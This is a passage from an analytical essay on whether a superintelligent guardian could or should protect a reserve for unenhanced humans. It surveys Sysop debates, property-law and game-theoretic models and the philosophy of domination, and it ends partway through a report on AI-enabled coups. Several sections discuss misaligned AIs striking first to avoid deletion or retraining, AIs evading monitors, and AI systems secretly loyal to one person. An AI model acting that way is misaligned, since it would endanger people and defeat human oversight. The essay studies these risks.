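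Tegmark's libertarian utopia has human-only zones but no guardian. Humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences live in peace because they respect property rights, the only rules enforced, and people may do what they like with what they own. The Earth is divided into machine zones, mixed zones and human-only zones, whose owners agreed early on to sell only to other humans. Of the four, this is the closest to the reserve that most supporters imagine, but it is also the least secure, because humans would be safe only as long as the superintelligences respected property they could easily take.

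The institute also asked people which of the futures they would prefer. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) charts the answers of the first 14,866 respondents, who were also asked whether they wanted superintelligence at all and who should be in control if it arrived. Anyone could take part, and the survey accompanied the book, so the respondents were probably much more interested in AI than most people are, which a large sample does not correct. The results show what interested readers preferred in 2017. They do not establish what a strong majority of humans would oppose, which is the information Goertzel's nanny would need.

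A later survey by the institute had a smaller but more useful sample. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports the views of 2,000 American adults. Three quarters wanted strong regulation of AI development, and a majority did not support developing human-level AI until someone could prove it safe and controllable. A nanny would be well above human level, so they would presumably want the same proof before anyone built one.

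### How much a limited guardian has to watch

A guardian whose only job is to stop all dangerous projects still has to find all of them. As with Yudkowsky's aggressors, small chances add up. If there were ten such projects a year and the guardian had a 99% chance of catching each one, it would probably miss at least one within seven years. To do much better, it would need to see into nearly every laboratory and computer on the planet, and have enough force to shut down a project that a major government wants to protect. It would then have most of a Sysop's powers, even if its mandate limited how it could use them.

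Goertzel more or less accepted this. He replied that surveillance technology was advancing quickly for ordinary commercial and political reasons, and cited *The Transparent Society*, in which David Brin argues that everyone will soon be able to see what everyone else is doing. That makes the nanny easier to build, but it doesn't answer the objection of someone who doesn't want to be watched. Brin also describes mutual watching, whereas nobody could watch the nanny the way it watched them.

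Transhumanists were arguing about automated policing well before the Sysop. In 1994 their magazine *Extropy* ran a forum on "nanarchy", with contributors including the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the programmer Hal Finney and Robin Hanson. Reboil's *Extropy*, a wiki page listing the magazine's contents, describes nanarchy as automated police and defence systems. The vocabulary was still unsettled, and "nanarchist" could mean roughly the kind of person such systems would police. *Naneologisms* (2008), a glossary of nanotechnology terms, traces that word to October 1991 and defines it as someone who gets round government control to use nanotechnology.

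A related idea was the "active shield". Finney (1999), in *Re: Re Active Shield concepts*, pictured it as an immune system of tiny robots that would spread through the environment, and perhaps through people's houses and bodies, and destroy any harmful nanomachine they met. He added that they might destroy machines that were merely unapproved. Recognising a harmful machine requires working out what each new device can do, whereas recognising an unapproved one requires only a list of approved machines. Such a list is far easier to build, but enforcing it would end unlicensed invention for the people living under the shield.

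Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher, mentioned the nanarchy forum in August 2001, when he told supporters of the Sysop that the magazine had already covered much of their argument. In *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots*, Sandberg (2001) pointed out that a monitor has to process about as much information as the society it monitors. It would therefore be a sizeable part of that society and would itself produce much that needed checking. The monitor would also have to grow whenever anything else became more complex, to stay ahead. The society would then either stop growing or end up inside a system that uses most of its resources to watch itself.

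How bad this is depends on how much less computing it takes to check a computation than to run it. If checking takes a fraction k of the original computing, and the monitor must also check itself, it will use a fraction k of all computing. At 1%, hardly anybody would notice. At 50%, the monitor would use as much computing as everything else combined, and at 90%, nine times as much. Sandberg assumed that k would be high. It might be low for ordinary activity, since a guardian can tell that a dairy farm is harmless without simulating it in detail, but it would be much higher for minds as clever as the guardian that were trying to hide something. Sandberg also thought some threats would be undecidable, meaning that no finite amount of computing could establish whether they were dangerous. The guardian would have to forbid these or accept the risk.

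The best reply to the surveillance objection is that a gatekeeper need only watch the few things that a superintelligence requires. With present methods these are easy to find, because training the most capable AIs takes enormous data centres full of specialised chips, and only a few factories can make the chips. The gatekeeper could inspect the data centres and factories without monitoring people's homes. It would need a lot of force in those few places, but most people would have as little contact with it as they have with inspectors of nuclear plants.

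This works while building a superintelligence takes vast resources. Goertzel's second premise implies that it will take fewer over time, and the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, shows that a mind can have at least human ability without a power station. The gatekeeper could stop research into more efficient methods, but then it would have to watch researchers as well as factories. It could instead limit how powerful any computer may be. Either policy leads to the permanent stagnation in Tegmark's scenario. A limited guardian can therefore leave people's private lives alone for a long time if it holds back their technology.

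People who want a human reserve might think this a good arrangement. They mean to live roughly as people do now, and an Earth with no very powerful computers would be fairly easy to guard from the inside. But everyone who wanted to leave and become something else would lose out, because the guardian exists to prevent exactly that. If it let them, they would soon have computers everywhere and minds to rival its own, and it could no longer learn much about their plans by inspecting a few factories.

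## The case for many powers and no single enforcer

Anders Sandberg wrote his objections to the Sysop in August 2001, in reply to Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute. Atkins feared that one "Blight", a hostile superintelligence from a Vernor Vinge novel, could wipe everybody out, and had asked what stable state was possible other than a Sysop or total death. Sandberg replied that stable states are dead states. He preferred a civilisation that keeps growing and changing, in which disasters happen and countermeasures emerge. He called this a self-organised critical state, a term from physics. The standard example is a pile of sand to which someone keeps adding grains. Most grains cause a small slide or none, a few cause very large ones, and the pile remains standing.

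Atkins replied about seven hours later that he did not believe in threats that no finite computation could identify, and he asked for an example. He thought the Sysop could simulate anything it met, unless the thing was bigger than the Sysop. But a simulation shows what a machine does only up to the point the simulation has reached. Suppose someone builds a device that searches for a whole-number solution to an equation and releases a poison if it finds one. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no general method can tell, for every such equation, whether a solution exists. The Sysop could run its copy of the device for a thousand years without finding a solution and still not know whether the real one was safe.

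So Sandberg was right about the theory, but a guardian doesn't have to predict everything. It could let the device run, watch the valve, and block it if it started to open. Atkins came close to this when he wrote that the Sysop would let people handle dangerous technologies and intervene only to stop their use against others. Undecidable threats matter mainly when the damage comes too quickly for anyone to step in. They would also be as hard for a thousand independent powers to detect as for one.

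A thousand powers would be harder to destroy than one, however. Sandberg pointed out that the Sysop might run into something deadly while looking for threats, and that everyone might then die because it had not let them disperse. Atkins replied that it would warn everyone it could, and that it could give up the arrangement if it turned out to be a failure. But a warning is not much use to people with no defences of their own, and the Sysop could not give up the arrangement if it had already been destroyed.

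Sandberg also compared the Sysop to an enlightened despot, who rules badly because he would need accurate information about what everybody wants, and no human ruler can have it. Atkins's best answer compared the Sysop to the Constitution of the United States, which prevents certain things but does not limit what people build on top of it. This answers much of the objection, since a ruler can forbid murder without knowing what else people want. It works less well for rules that depend on consent, as most of the Sysop's would.

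The comparison also supports Sandberg's argument. Judges, legislators, state governments and voters enforce the Constitution against one another, and it holds because none of them can easily overrule all the rest. The Sysop would set, interpret and enforce the rules by itself.

Atkins had a better answer to the problem of a monitor that has to grow with the society it watches. He thought the Sysop need only be as intelligent as the most complex mind in its territory, and could send copies of itself wherever people settled. Once it had worked out what a new thing did, it could store the "recipe" and recognise the thing next time. He expected the resources needed to stay fairly steady, like those spent on electricity or government. That is plausible as long as most new things resemble old ones, but the Sysop would still have to keep up with the most intelligent mind it watched, without falling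 behind even once.

Sandberg made the stronger argument about the Sysop, but he did not show that his alternative was safe, and he admitted that it was messy and hard to analyse. Atkins replied that gambling was not a scenario and that he would mind even a catastrophe that killed only 100,000 people. He also said that the burden of proof lay on both of them, which seems fair.

The sandpile model is especially worrying for a human reserve. A civilisation spread over thousands of worlds could lose one and recover, and its members might reasonably call that safe. But nearly all unenhanced humans would live on the same world, so they would need some reason to think that the large slides would happen elsewhere.

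### Law instead of shared values

In *Prefer Law to Values*, Robin Hanson (2009) reported that most of his law and economics students wanted future robots to be weak, short, stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. Experts at a workshop after that year's Singularity Summit mostly accepted powerful robots, but thought it very important that they have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed the main point. He argued that people who had to leave their country would look for a place where they could sell their skills, buy good things cheaply, and not fear for their lives or property. They would not look for stupid and sickly inhabitants, or choose a country from a survey of national values.

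Hanson argued that until robots become vastly more capable than humans, people should want them to be capable and law-abiding, because such robots make good trading partners. Later, when humans have few skills to offer, they will be like people choosing a country to retire to, and will mostly need neighbours who respect their property. If robots keep the peace with humans under the same law they use among themselves, human "retirement income" should buy a "comfortable if not central place" in a very rich universe.

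It matters a great deal that humans and robots share the same property law. The robots would respect human property even without liking humans, as long as they needed that law for their own dealings and found exceptions risky. An AI that helped to seize the Earth because its owners were slow and weak would support a rule that a newer, faster AI could later use against it. A lone superintelligence would have no such fear, so this protection exists only in a world of many powers.

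The Earth would also be a small prize. An AI that owned a tenth of the Solar System's mass would lose more on average than it gained by taking the Earth, even if the chance of losing its holdings in a war were only one in a thousand. If the Sun's mass is useless, the chance would have to be above about 2% for this to be true. In either case, the other property owners could protect the Earth even if they weren't very reliable.

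History gives some reason for doubt. European settlers had elaborate property law and took indigenous land anyway. Australian law treated the continent as having belonged to nobody before the British arrived, and the High Court rejected that view only in 1992. Meanwhile, the settlers' own titles were quite secure. An exception to a law can last if everyone can see who falls under it and the people who benefit never expect to fall under it themselves. An exception for biological humans would meet both conditions, because the category is very clear and no AI would expect to become a biological human.

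One reader asked Hanson why engineers who could make robots value obeying the law would not give them other good values too. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a post replying to Hanson, gives a good answer. Outsiders can check whether an AI follows a simple rule, but they can't check whether it has good values, so they would have to trust whoever built it. The post compares AIs to companies. It is hard to find out whether a company gives its workers proper toilet breaks, and virtually impossible to find out whether its policy on breaks is the best one by some agreed set of values.

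The post supports Hanson's view only for a world in which AI improves in steps and no single agent outgrows all of human society for a long time. According to the post, values are probably the thing to focus on if the first powerful AI will control everything almost at once. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about law partly because they disagree about how fast this will happen. Another of Hanson's readers added that markets have been fair only where people stopped the powerful from cheating, so the law would also have to prevent any AI from centralising power.

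Even perfect respect for property rights would not guarantee a reserve. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson argues that trade, contract, law and treaties let people with different values live in peace, but he concedes that the rich may still outbid them. If humans kept their savings in farmland that gained 5% a year while the AI economy grew by 50% a year, their share of all wealth would fall more than a thousandfold in 20 years, and some of them would be tempted to sell. The owners of Tegmark's human-only zones agreed to sell only to other humans, but their descendants might want to cancel the agreement, and buyers would have plenty of money to help them.

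Hanson's *Chalmers Reply #2* also proposes a way to deal with AIs whose values drift: contracts in which older generations pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties. Hanson thinks this is far easier and safer than the ideal described by the philosopher David Chalmers, in which people could prove that AIs, and any AIs those AIs built, would always have certain benign values. The owners of the Earth could pay each generation of AIs to respect the border and to pass on the obligation. They would need an income that never ran out, in something the AIs still wanted.

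### Making peace pay

Hanson's argument does not explain why either side would keep to the law when it could win by breaking it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein try to answer this with a game between two players, "humans" and "AIs". They assume that the AIs have goals that conflict with people's, can plan strategically, and have moderate power, so they might win a war against humanity but could also lose a lot by trying.

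The game is set under present law, under which an AI is its owner's property. If a company's AI pursues the wrong goals, the company has good reason to switch it off or retrain it, and the police would side with the company. The AI can foresee this, so it has good reason to strike first. Each player can either attack, by trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other. If both ignore each other, each gets 3,000 points. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000, because the war destroys much of what they were fighting over.

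Each side scores higher by attacking, whatever the other side does. Against a peaceful opponent, an attacker gets 5,000 points instead of 3,000, and against a hostile one, 1,000 instead of nothing. So both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by staying peaceful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A promise not to attack would not help, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it. Threatening to punish the AI would not help either, since it already expects to be deleted.

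Salib and Goldstein also consider giving AIs only basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted. In their example, humans still make the AI work for them but give up 1,500 points of their own to treat it better. The AI gets 1,500 for obeying, more than the 1,000 it would get from a war, and the humans get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 points to the humans instead of 5,000, no such deal works, because the AI would need at least 1,000 and the humans would be left with 2,999 at most. The AI would also have reason to doubt that humans would keep up the protections, since they would be giving something up for as long as the protections lasted.

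Their own proposal is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. Courts can enforce bargains of that size, and each one leaves both sides a little better off. In the model, each side gains 3 points per round of trade. An attack can gain 5,000 points at once, but it ends the trade. If the trade continues, each side has 5,001 points after 1,667 rounds.

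| What the players do | Under present law | With rights to contract and own property |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
| Only one attacks | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the victim | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the victim |
| Neither attacks | 3,000 each | 3 each per round, for as long as they trade |

Each side now does best to trade if the other trades, but still does best to attack if the other attacks. This makes the game a "stag hunt", in which each side's choice depends on how much it trusts the other. If the whole future of trade is worth 6,000 points to each side, trading is the better choice as long as the chance that the other will attack is below 50%. If trade is worth only 5,100, that chance must be below about 9%. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, while humans could still exploit AIs safely, because giving up that advantage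 would show that humans meant to cooperate.

They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and a 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. This is decent evidence about groups that had roughly equal abilities and something to sell each other, but much weaker evidence about humans and minds that far exceed them.

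The result also depends on patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, or valuing future gains less than present ones, and say in a note that including it would generally require more rounds. But if each round is worth only a fraction d of the one before, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − d) points, which is more than 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. Below that, no number of rounds is enough. The point values are illustrative, but a similar limit applies whatever the values are. For example, an AI that discounts the future by 5% a year will keep the peace only if a year's trade is worth more than 5% of what it could seize.

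### When humans have little left to sell

That condition will probably get harder to meet, because human work may lose its value to AIs as they improve. Salib and Goldstein reply with the economists' idea of comparative advantage. Their example is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. An accountant would need an hour and charge $300. The lawyer is faster, but she should still hire the accountant, because her half hour is worth $500.

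An AI might hire humans for the same reason. Salib and Goldstein imagine one that wants only to find prime numbers and never has enough computer chips. It could run robots to maintain its servers, but this would use chips that could be finding primes, so it pays humans to do the work. Humans don't need advanced chips to live, so the AI can spare what they need. But if it is short of energy, hiring them makes no sense, because humans use energy too and do less with it. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would want to take all the energy for itself and let people starve.

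Comparative advantage can keep humans trading with an AI of any intelligence, but it does not guarantee that human wages will cover the cost of living. Horses could still pull ploughs after farmers bought tractors, but most horses' work was no longer worth the cost of their feed.

An AI that reserved the Earth for humans would give up far more energy than it takes to feed them. A person needs about 100 watts of food energy, which a superintelligence might willingly provide to a useful worker. The sunlight that reaches the Earth comes to about 20 million watts for each of its eight billion people. Comparative advantage might give an AI a reason to keep some humans alive near its servers, but no reason to leave them a planet.

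Humans could also sell land, metals and energy, but Salib and Goldstein point out that this supports peace only until the AIs have bought what they want. People on a reserve would be refusing to sell the most valuable thing they had. They would also have turned down one of the remedies Salib and Goldstein suggest, using brain-computer links to keep human skills worth buying.

The prospect of trade ending could lead to an attack long before trade ended. Salib and Goldstein note that their peaceful outcome requires a game with no fixed number of rounds. If both sides could see that human work would be worthless by a certain date, the AI would have a reason to attack just before it, humans would have a reason to attack a little earlier, and so on back to the present. The model also assumes that an attacker ends up with 5,000 points, however much it has already earned from trade. A real attacker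 would presumably keep its earnings, which would make a late attack more tempting than it is in the model.

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, also questions the usual view that a misaligned superintelligence would destroy humanity. He argues that constraining a powerful agent is an old problem and that classic economic logic applies to it. Economists have long argued, for instance, that a ruler who expects to stay in power does better by taxing his subjects every year than by robbing them once. This offers some reassurance to people who produce something the ruler wants, but the people living on an Earth reserved for humans might produce nothing that a superintelligence wants.

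Salib and Goldstein don't claim that their proposal would work against an AI that could defeat humanity with almost no losses and had nothing to gain from trade. Whether or not such an AI had rights, they write, "We are dead either way." They want to stop AIs from becoming that powerful, so the law would forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight, and AIs would have no right to copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. AIs might have to log their computer use and share copies of themselves with regulators, and could face penalties far larger than the immediate harm they caused. Humans might also prepare a way to cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, so that AIs would lose a lot even if they attacked successfully.

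These measures would help keep humans worth trading with and dangerous to attack. They would also require inspectors to watch computers about as closely as Tegmark's gatekeeper does, even as the AIs got smarter. The inspectors could be human at first, but they would probably need AI help before long, and whoever supplied it would have much of an enforcer's power.

The proposal also fits awkwardly with a reserve, because AIs with full property rights could buy land on Earth. The law would have to let them own anything except that land. Such an exception has precedent, since many countries already restrict land purchases by foreigners, but it would last only as long as humans had a say in the law.

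### Two economies that ignore each other

Trade protects humans only if AIs want something from them. *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium*, a 2025 LessWrong post by mkualquiera, assumes they won't. It predicts that artificial superintelligence (ASI) will want resources that humans don't value or even understand, and will move to places that suit computers, such as orbital platforms and asteroids. The two economies would then separate. Humans would go on farming, making things and looking after one another, and their descendants might feel as if ASI had never happened. The post argues that the greatest danger is forcing an ASI to stay inside the human economy, where it would compete for the things people need.

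This would give humans a reserve without anyone having to grant or guard it. But the commenters saw no reason to expect an ASI to leave everything humans need untouched. One suggested that it might block out the Sun for a year or ten to get more computing power, and only then learn how to do without the Earth. Another pointed out that the Earth's resources are easier to reach than an asteroid's for anything that starts here, and that an ASI would face barely any competition from humans in taking them. People's higher wants have also led them to do far more farming and mining, rather than freeing them from either.

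mkualquiera replied that the Earth is a tiny part of the Solar System, and that humans need only make it slightly harder to take apart than the rest. For an ASI with industry in space, this is a reasonable hope. Lifting a kilogram out of the Earth's gravity takes about 17 kilowatt-hours in principle, which is not much, but it is a cost that asteroid miners would avoid. A new ASI would have no industry in space, and all its factories and power stations would be on Earth. mkualquiera conceded that the transition would be extremely dangerous, that nothing guaranteed a safe passage through it, and that the best course was not to build ASI at all. The post is still useful, in mkualquiera's view, because somebody is almost certain to build one by accident.

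Trade might keep the peace while AIs still need people, and separation might keep it once they no longer need the Earth. Neither argument covers the period that could come in between, when AIs need the Earth's metals, power and factories but not its people. Hanson's argument might cover that period, if it were in enough AIs' own interest to defend property law. Bostrom thinks competition among AIs would erode such protections.

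Separation might still need an enforcer. Another commenter asked whether the first ASI would have to interfere with humans to stop them from building more. mkualquiera thought it usually wouldn't need to, but would start to see human space as a threat if people tried to build new ASIs to serve the human economy. To prevent this, the two sides would have to agree on the separation and bind themselves to it in advance. The ASI would probably watch humans, make sure they respected the boundary, and occasionally help them, partly so that they never became desperate enough to interfere with it. mkualquiera compared this to keeping a nature preserve. The humans inside would be free to run their own affairs as long as they never built anything that could challenge the ASI outside, and the ASI would decide what counted as a challenge.

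## The case against giving any AI this power

The humans in mkualquiera's picture would live like animals in a well-run preserve, undisturbed but on terms that somebody else sets. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined something similar in 1970, saying that once computers got control, people might never get it back, and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Most writers who take this prospect seriously have looked for ways to ensure that the owner is kind. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that having an owner is itself what is wrong with being a pet, so kindness would not solve the problem.

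### Freedom as non-domination

Sparrow takes his idea of freedom from Philip Pettit, who revived a political tradition that goes back to ancient Rome. To the Romans, a slave with an indulgent master was still a slave. In Pettit's definition, one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary in this sense if nothing forces the powerful agent to respect other people's interests as they themselves see them, even if the interference is neither random nor cruel.

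Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, describes an employer who could fire a worker for speaking for or against the government, but who lets the worker say anything at election time. Nobody interferes with the worker, but the worker still speaks only with the employer's permission. A democratic state interferes with people all the time, for instance by taxing them, but it need not dominate them if they can challenge what it does and ultimately remove it.

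Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's argument as a list of premises. Slightly shortened, it runs:

1. We should want to be free.
2. If we should want to be free, we should not want anything to dominate us.
3. A friendly superintelligence would dominate us.
4. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Few people would reject the first premise outright, and the second follows from Pettit's account of freedom. Most of Sparrow's paper defends the third by considering ways a friendly AI might avoid being a master.

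A superintelligence might interfere only for people's own good, but Sparrow replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. It might instead ask people what they wanted and then do it, as a government department carries out a parliament's decisions. This is better, but Sparrow thinks power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason", which requires more than listening. Citizens who are not convinced must be able to stop the government, if necessary by overthrowing it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. Writers on friendly AI generally accept this, which is why they care so much about making it friendly.

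Sparrow argues that even if a superintelligence's makers guaranteed that it would never want to harm anyone, people would still be at its mercy, because it could harm them if it wanted to. He concedes that they would be free if its design made it impossible for it ever to want this. But he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and he is unsure whether a machine with fixed desires would count as an agent. Its fixed idea of human interests might also come to differ from what people wanted. His distinction is very fine, since an AI that will never want to harm anyone would always behave exactly like one that can never want to.

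People pass Pettit's "eyeball test" if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Sparrow expects humans to fail this test with any superintelligence. They would try to please the superintelligence, as dogs try to please their owners, and would struggle to make plans while worrying about how it might react.

A well-hidden guardian would not have these effects, because people don't flatter a power they haven't noticed. But Pettit holds that people can be under someone's power without knowing it, and that those who find out later will see that they were not fully free. The farmer who lives to old age on the reserve without ever dealing with the guardian therefore has a master too.

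If Sparrow is right, several distinctions that supporters of a guardian rely on matter much less. Yudkowsky said that a Sysop could have absolute physical power without the social power of a dictator, but on Pettit's account the physical power is enough to make it a master. Tegmark's gatekeeper would be just as much a master, even though it interferes as little as possible, because its narrow mandate limits its goals and not its power.

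Luck uses an analogy with flying to show why this matters. People board planes although a crash would kill them, because crashes are rare and the best outcome is a safe arrival. If the best outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived after a few traumatic days, people could decide to stay home without knowing the odds of a crash. Similarly, if life under a friendly AI is bad, there is little point in calculating how likely the AI is to be friendly, unless the alternatives are worse.

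### Is an idle master so bad?

Many people think of freedom as what Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, which requires only that nobody actually prevents you from doing what you want. The pedestrians on Yudkowsky's Old Earth would be very free by this standard. The Sysop would stop them from building weapons or tormenting digital minds, but it would also stop anyone from robbing, invading or enslaving them. Sparrow suspects that negative liberty appeals to writers on friendly AI partly because rich technology investors fund their organisations. That may be true, but it doesn't show that these writers are wrong about freedom.

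Someone who counts only interference can still worry about unused power, in proportion to the chance that its owner will use it. They would much prefer an enforcer with a one in a million chance of seriously wronging a given citizen each year to a government with a one in a thousand chance. Pettit agrees that the probability matters, but he thinks people have a separate reason to object to being in someone's power, however unlikely that person is to use it.

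Sparrow's best example is the marriage in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, where law and custom give Torvald power over his wife Nora. Even if Torvald were entirely well-meaning and regretted having the power, most people today would want to change the law. This is good evidence that domination is bad in itself. It is weaker evidence of how bad domination is, because a society gives up very little by freeing Nora, whereas everyone might die without a guardian. Sparrow accepts that in some circumstances people should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets. His argument therefore gives a strong reason against having a guardian, but does not show that having one would always be wrong.

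Luck questions the first premise. He points out that the same argument would apply to God, who could also interfere at will and whom nobody could overthrow. People who hope that God exists must therefore reject one of the premises. Luck suggests that they should want only as much freedom as is compatible with a power that interferes when it is right to do so.

To support this, Luck imagines a future humanity, corrupted by luxury, that decides to attack every alien civilisation that might one day threaten it. If its AI cannot act against human interests, humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. If the AI can, it prevents the attack. The second future is plainly better, although the humans in it have a master. He also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some dominating power over their children, because removing it would deprive the children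 of care and intimacy.

The story about aliens shows that domination can be worthwhile when it protects people its subjects would otherwise harm. That gives little support for dominating a reserve whose inhabitants are too weak to threaten anyone outside. The comparison with children is also imperfect, because children grow up, while unenhanced humans would need their guardian for as long as the reserve lasted. God, in the version Luck uses, is perfectly good by definition, but an AI would have to be built and would be only as good as its makers managed to make it.

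Luck is not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of master. In *There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"*, Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) go further and call his approach highly problematic if people understand how a superintelligent AI works, and even more so if they don't.

### Mountains and lifeguards

Yudkowsky could object that a Sysop is nothing like an employer or a husband. He compared it to a law of physics, and nobody thinks gravity enslaves them. Pettit would agree about gravity, because on his account only an agent that knows it has the power to interfere can dominate. A mountain range that kept every outsider off the Earth would protect the people behind it without dominating them.

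But an enforcer, unlike a mountain range, has to make judgments, such as whether a person has consented or whether an approaching ship is an attack. Pettit describes an agent as a system that can reliably achieve a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its picture of them. He includes agents that can only choose from a list of ready-made plans, such as a team of lifeguards, who would dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. An enforcer that judged who was fit to enter or leave the Earth would be in much the same position.

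In Gordon Worley's Unix Scenario, no conscious mind enforces the rules. This case is harder to classify because it isn't clear whether such a system could know about its own power. An even simpler device, such as a minefield that destroyed anything crossing a fixed line, would dominate nobody, but a superintelligent attacker would probably get past it. An enforcer needs to judge and adapt to respond to new kinds of attack, and those same abilities would let it rule.

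### One master or a thousand

The most serious difficulty for Sparrow is that people might have worse masters without a guardian. Pettit holds that domination will be widespread wherever there is no law, and that goodwill among the strong does not end it. If unenhanced humans lived beside a thousand superintelligences, any of which could take the Earth without the others stopping it, the humans would have a thousand masters, even if all of them were friendly. A guardian strong enough to hold off all thousand would leave humans with only one master.

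Pettit similarly justifies the state as a way to protect people from one another, though they then have to guard against the state itself. Citizens can hope to do this because together they are strong enough to constrain it, but the people on a reserve would not be strong enough to constrain a superintelligence.

Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have comparable minds. He concludes that better institutions could not prevent domination if the gap in ability were permanent, and that the problem needs new theory. He thinks the existing theory that best accommodates such a ruler is one that treats it as a trustee. People need not have chosen the trustee, but it must act in their interest and they must be able to revoke its authority, which the gap in ability makes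 difficult.

So Sparrow has a stronger case against building superintelligence than against having an enforcer once superintelligences exist, because refusing a guardian at that stage would not make anybody free. He reaches roughly the same conclusion, saying that if AI research might lead to superintelligence, people should reconsider whether to do it at all.

### Politics in place of a guardian

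People who want no machine in charge generally want human institutions instead. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard argued that Yudkowsky's institute had ignored politics. He predicted that the most dangerous AIs would run on the five-billion-dollar computers of corporations and governments, not on researchers' five-thousand-dollar desktop machines. Corporations would build AIs that valued profit, and governments would build ones that valued political and military power. Researchers' good intentions would make little difference, because wealthy organisations would hire the researchers, or buy or seize their discoveries.

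Hibbard wanted a strong public movement to demand regulation, with an agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules, as governments already regulate cars and household chemicals. He also complained that the institute's guidelines used words such as "good" and "mistaken" without strict definitions, so a company could claim to follow the guidelines while defining the words to suit itself. He accused the institute of contempt for the democratic process, which reminded him of his debates with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s.

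Yudkowsky replied within a day that "there is nothing to fight over". He thought that anyone who knew how to give an AI particular values would also know how to give it values that fairly represented humanity. Anyone who didn't know would get something they hadn't asked for, and would probably destroy the world by accident. He therefore saw a fight over an AI's values as a fight over who got to commit suicide. He also rejected six assumptions he attributed to Hibbard, including that AI would improve gradually, with no decisive first AI, and that government workers could tell whether a design was safe by inspecting it.

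Hibbard was right about the money, since the leading AIs now come from companies with very expensive computers. Yudkowsky was right that inspectors would struggle to read an AI's values from its design. But someone who knows how to build a fair AI may not want to build one. Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that anyone who had mastered such a difficult art would use it for something "small and mean". This is a guess about character, and many brilliant people have worked for bad governments. Aligning an AI with one person might also be easier than aligning it with everybody.

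Yudkowsky has since come to support government enforcement, but not for Hibbard's reasons. The ban he now wants would require inspectors only to find and count chips, not to understand an AI's morality. Hibbard, by contrast, wanted a powerful AI that served everyone because the public had forced its makers to build it that way. By Sparrow's standard, that AI could still be a master even though the public had helped to choose it.

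A broader coalition now supports prohibiting the development of superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute launched its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025, and Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported it the same day. The statement calls for a ban to be lifted only once most scientists agree that superintelligence can be developed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it.

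*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists early signatories as different as the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Another was Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who had said in 2015 that people would want to be "the family pet" of intelligent machines. More than 133,000 people had signed by April 2026, according to Rost.

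The statement does not permanently rule out a guardian. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it was not a ban in the usual sense, just a demand for adequate safety measures. If both conditions were met, somebody could build a guardian. Sparrow's objection might hold even then, because the public could vote for a master, and if nobody could later reverse that vote, the voters' children would be in the master's power too. The requirement that superintelligence be developed "controllably" would meet his objection if it meant that ordinary people could always stop the machine.

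On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He proposed four guardrails: people should be able to tell when an AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts should be able to check their work, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he wants the G20, a group of large economies, to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at a summit in November 2027.

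Burnham was talking about the AIs companies are building now, not guardians of the Earth. But if "always" is taken literally, his principle would exclude the Sysop, Goertzel's nanny with its 200-year term, and any other gatekeeper that people could not switch off. It would allow an enforcer that took orders, but who gave those orders would then matter a great deal.

### Control by a few

US President Donald Trump also believes in a kind of human control. In a September post quoted by ABC News, he dismissed other guardrails and wrote that AI needs only a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Burnham wants AI's future to be shaped by elected governments that serve the public. Both arrangements would keep humans in control, but most people would have much less say under Trump's.

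Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, explains how human control could become control by one person. Even dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AIs that could do all those jobs would remove this check. The report identifies three dangers:

- A leader could openly replace people with AIs that obey only him.
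- The head of an AI project could secretly make its systems loyal to himself, and have each generation build the same loyalty into the next.
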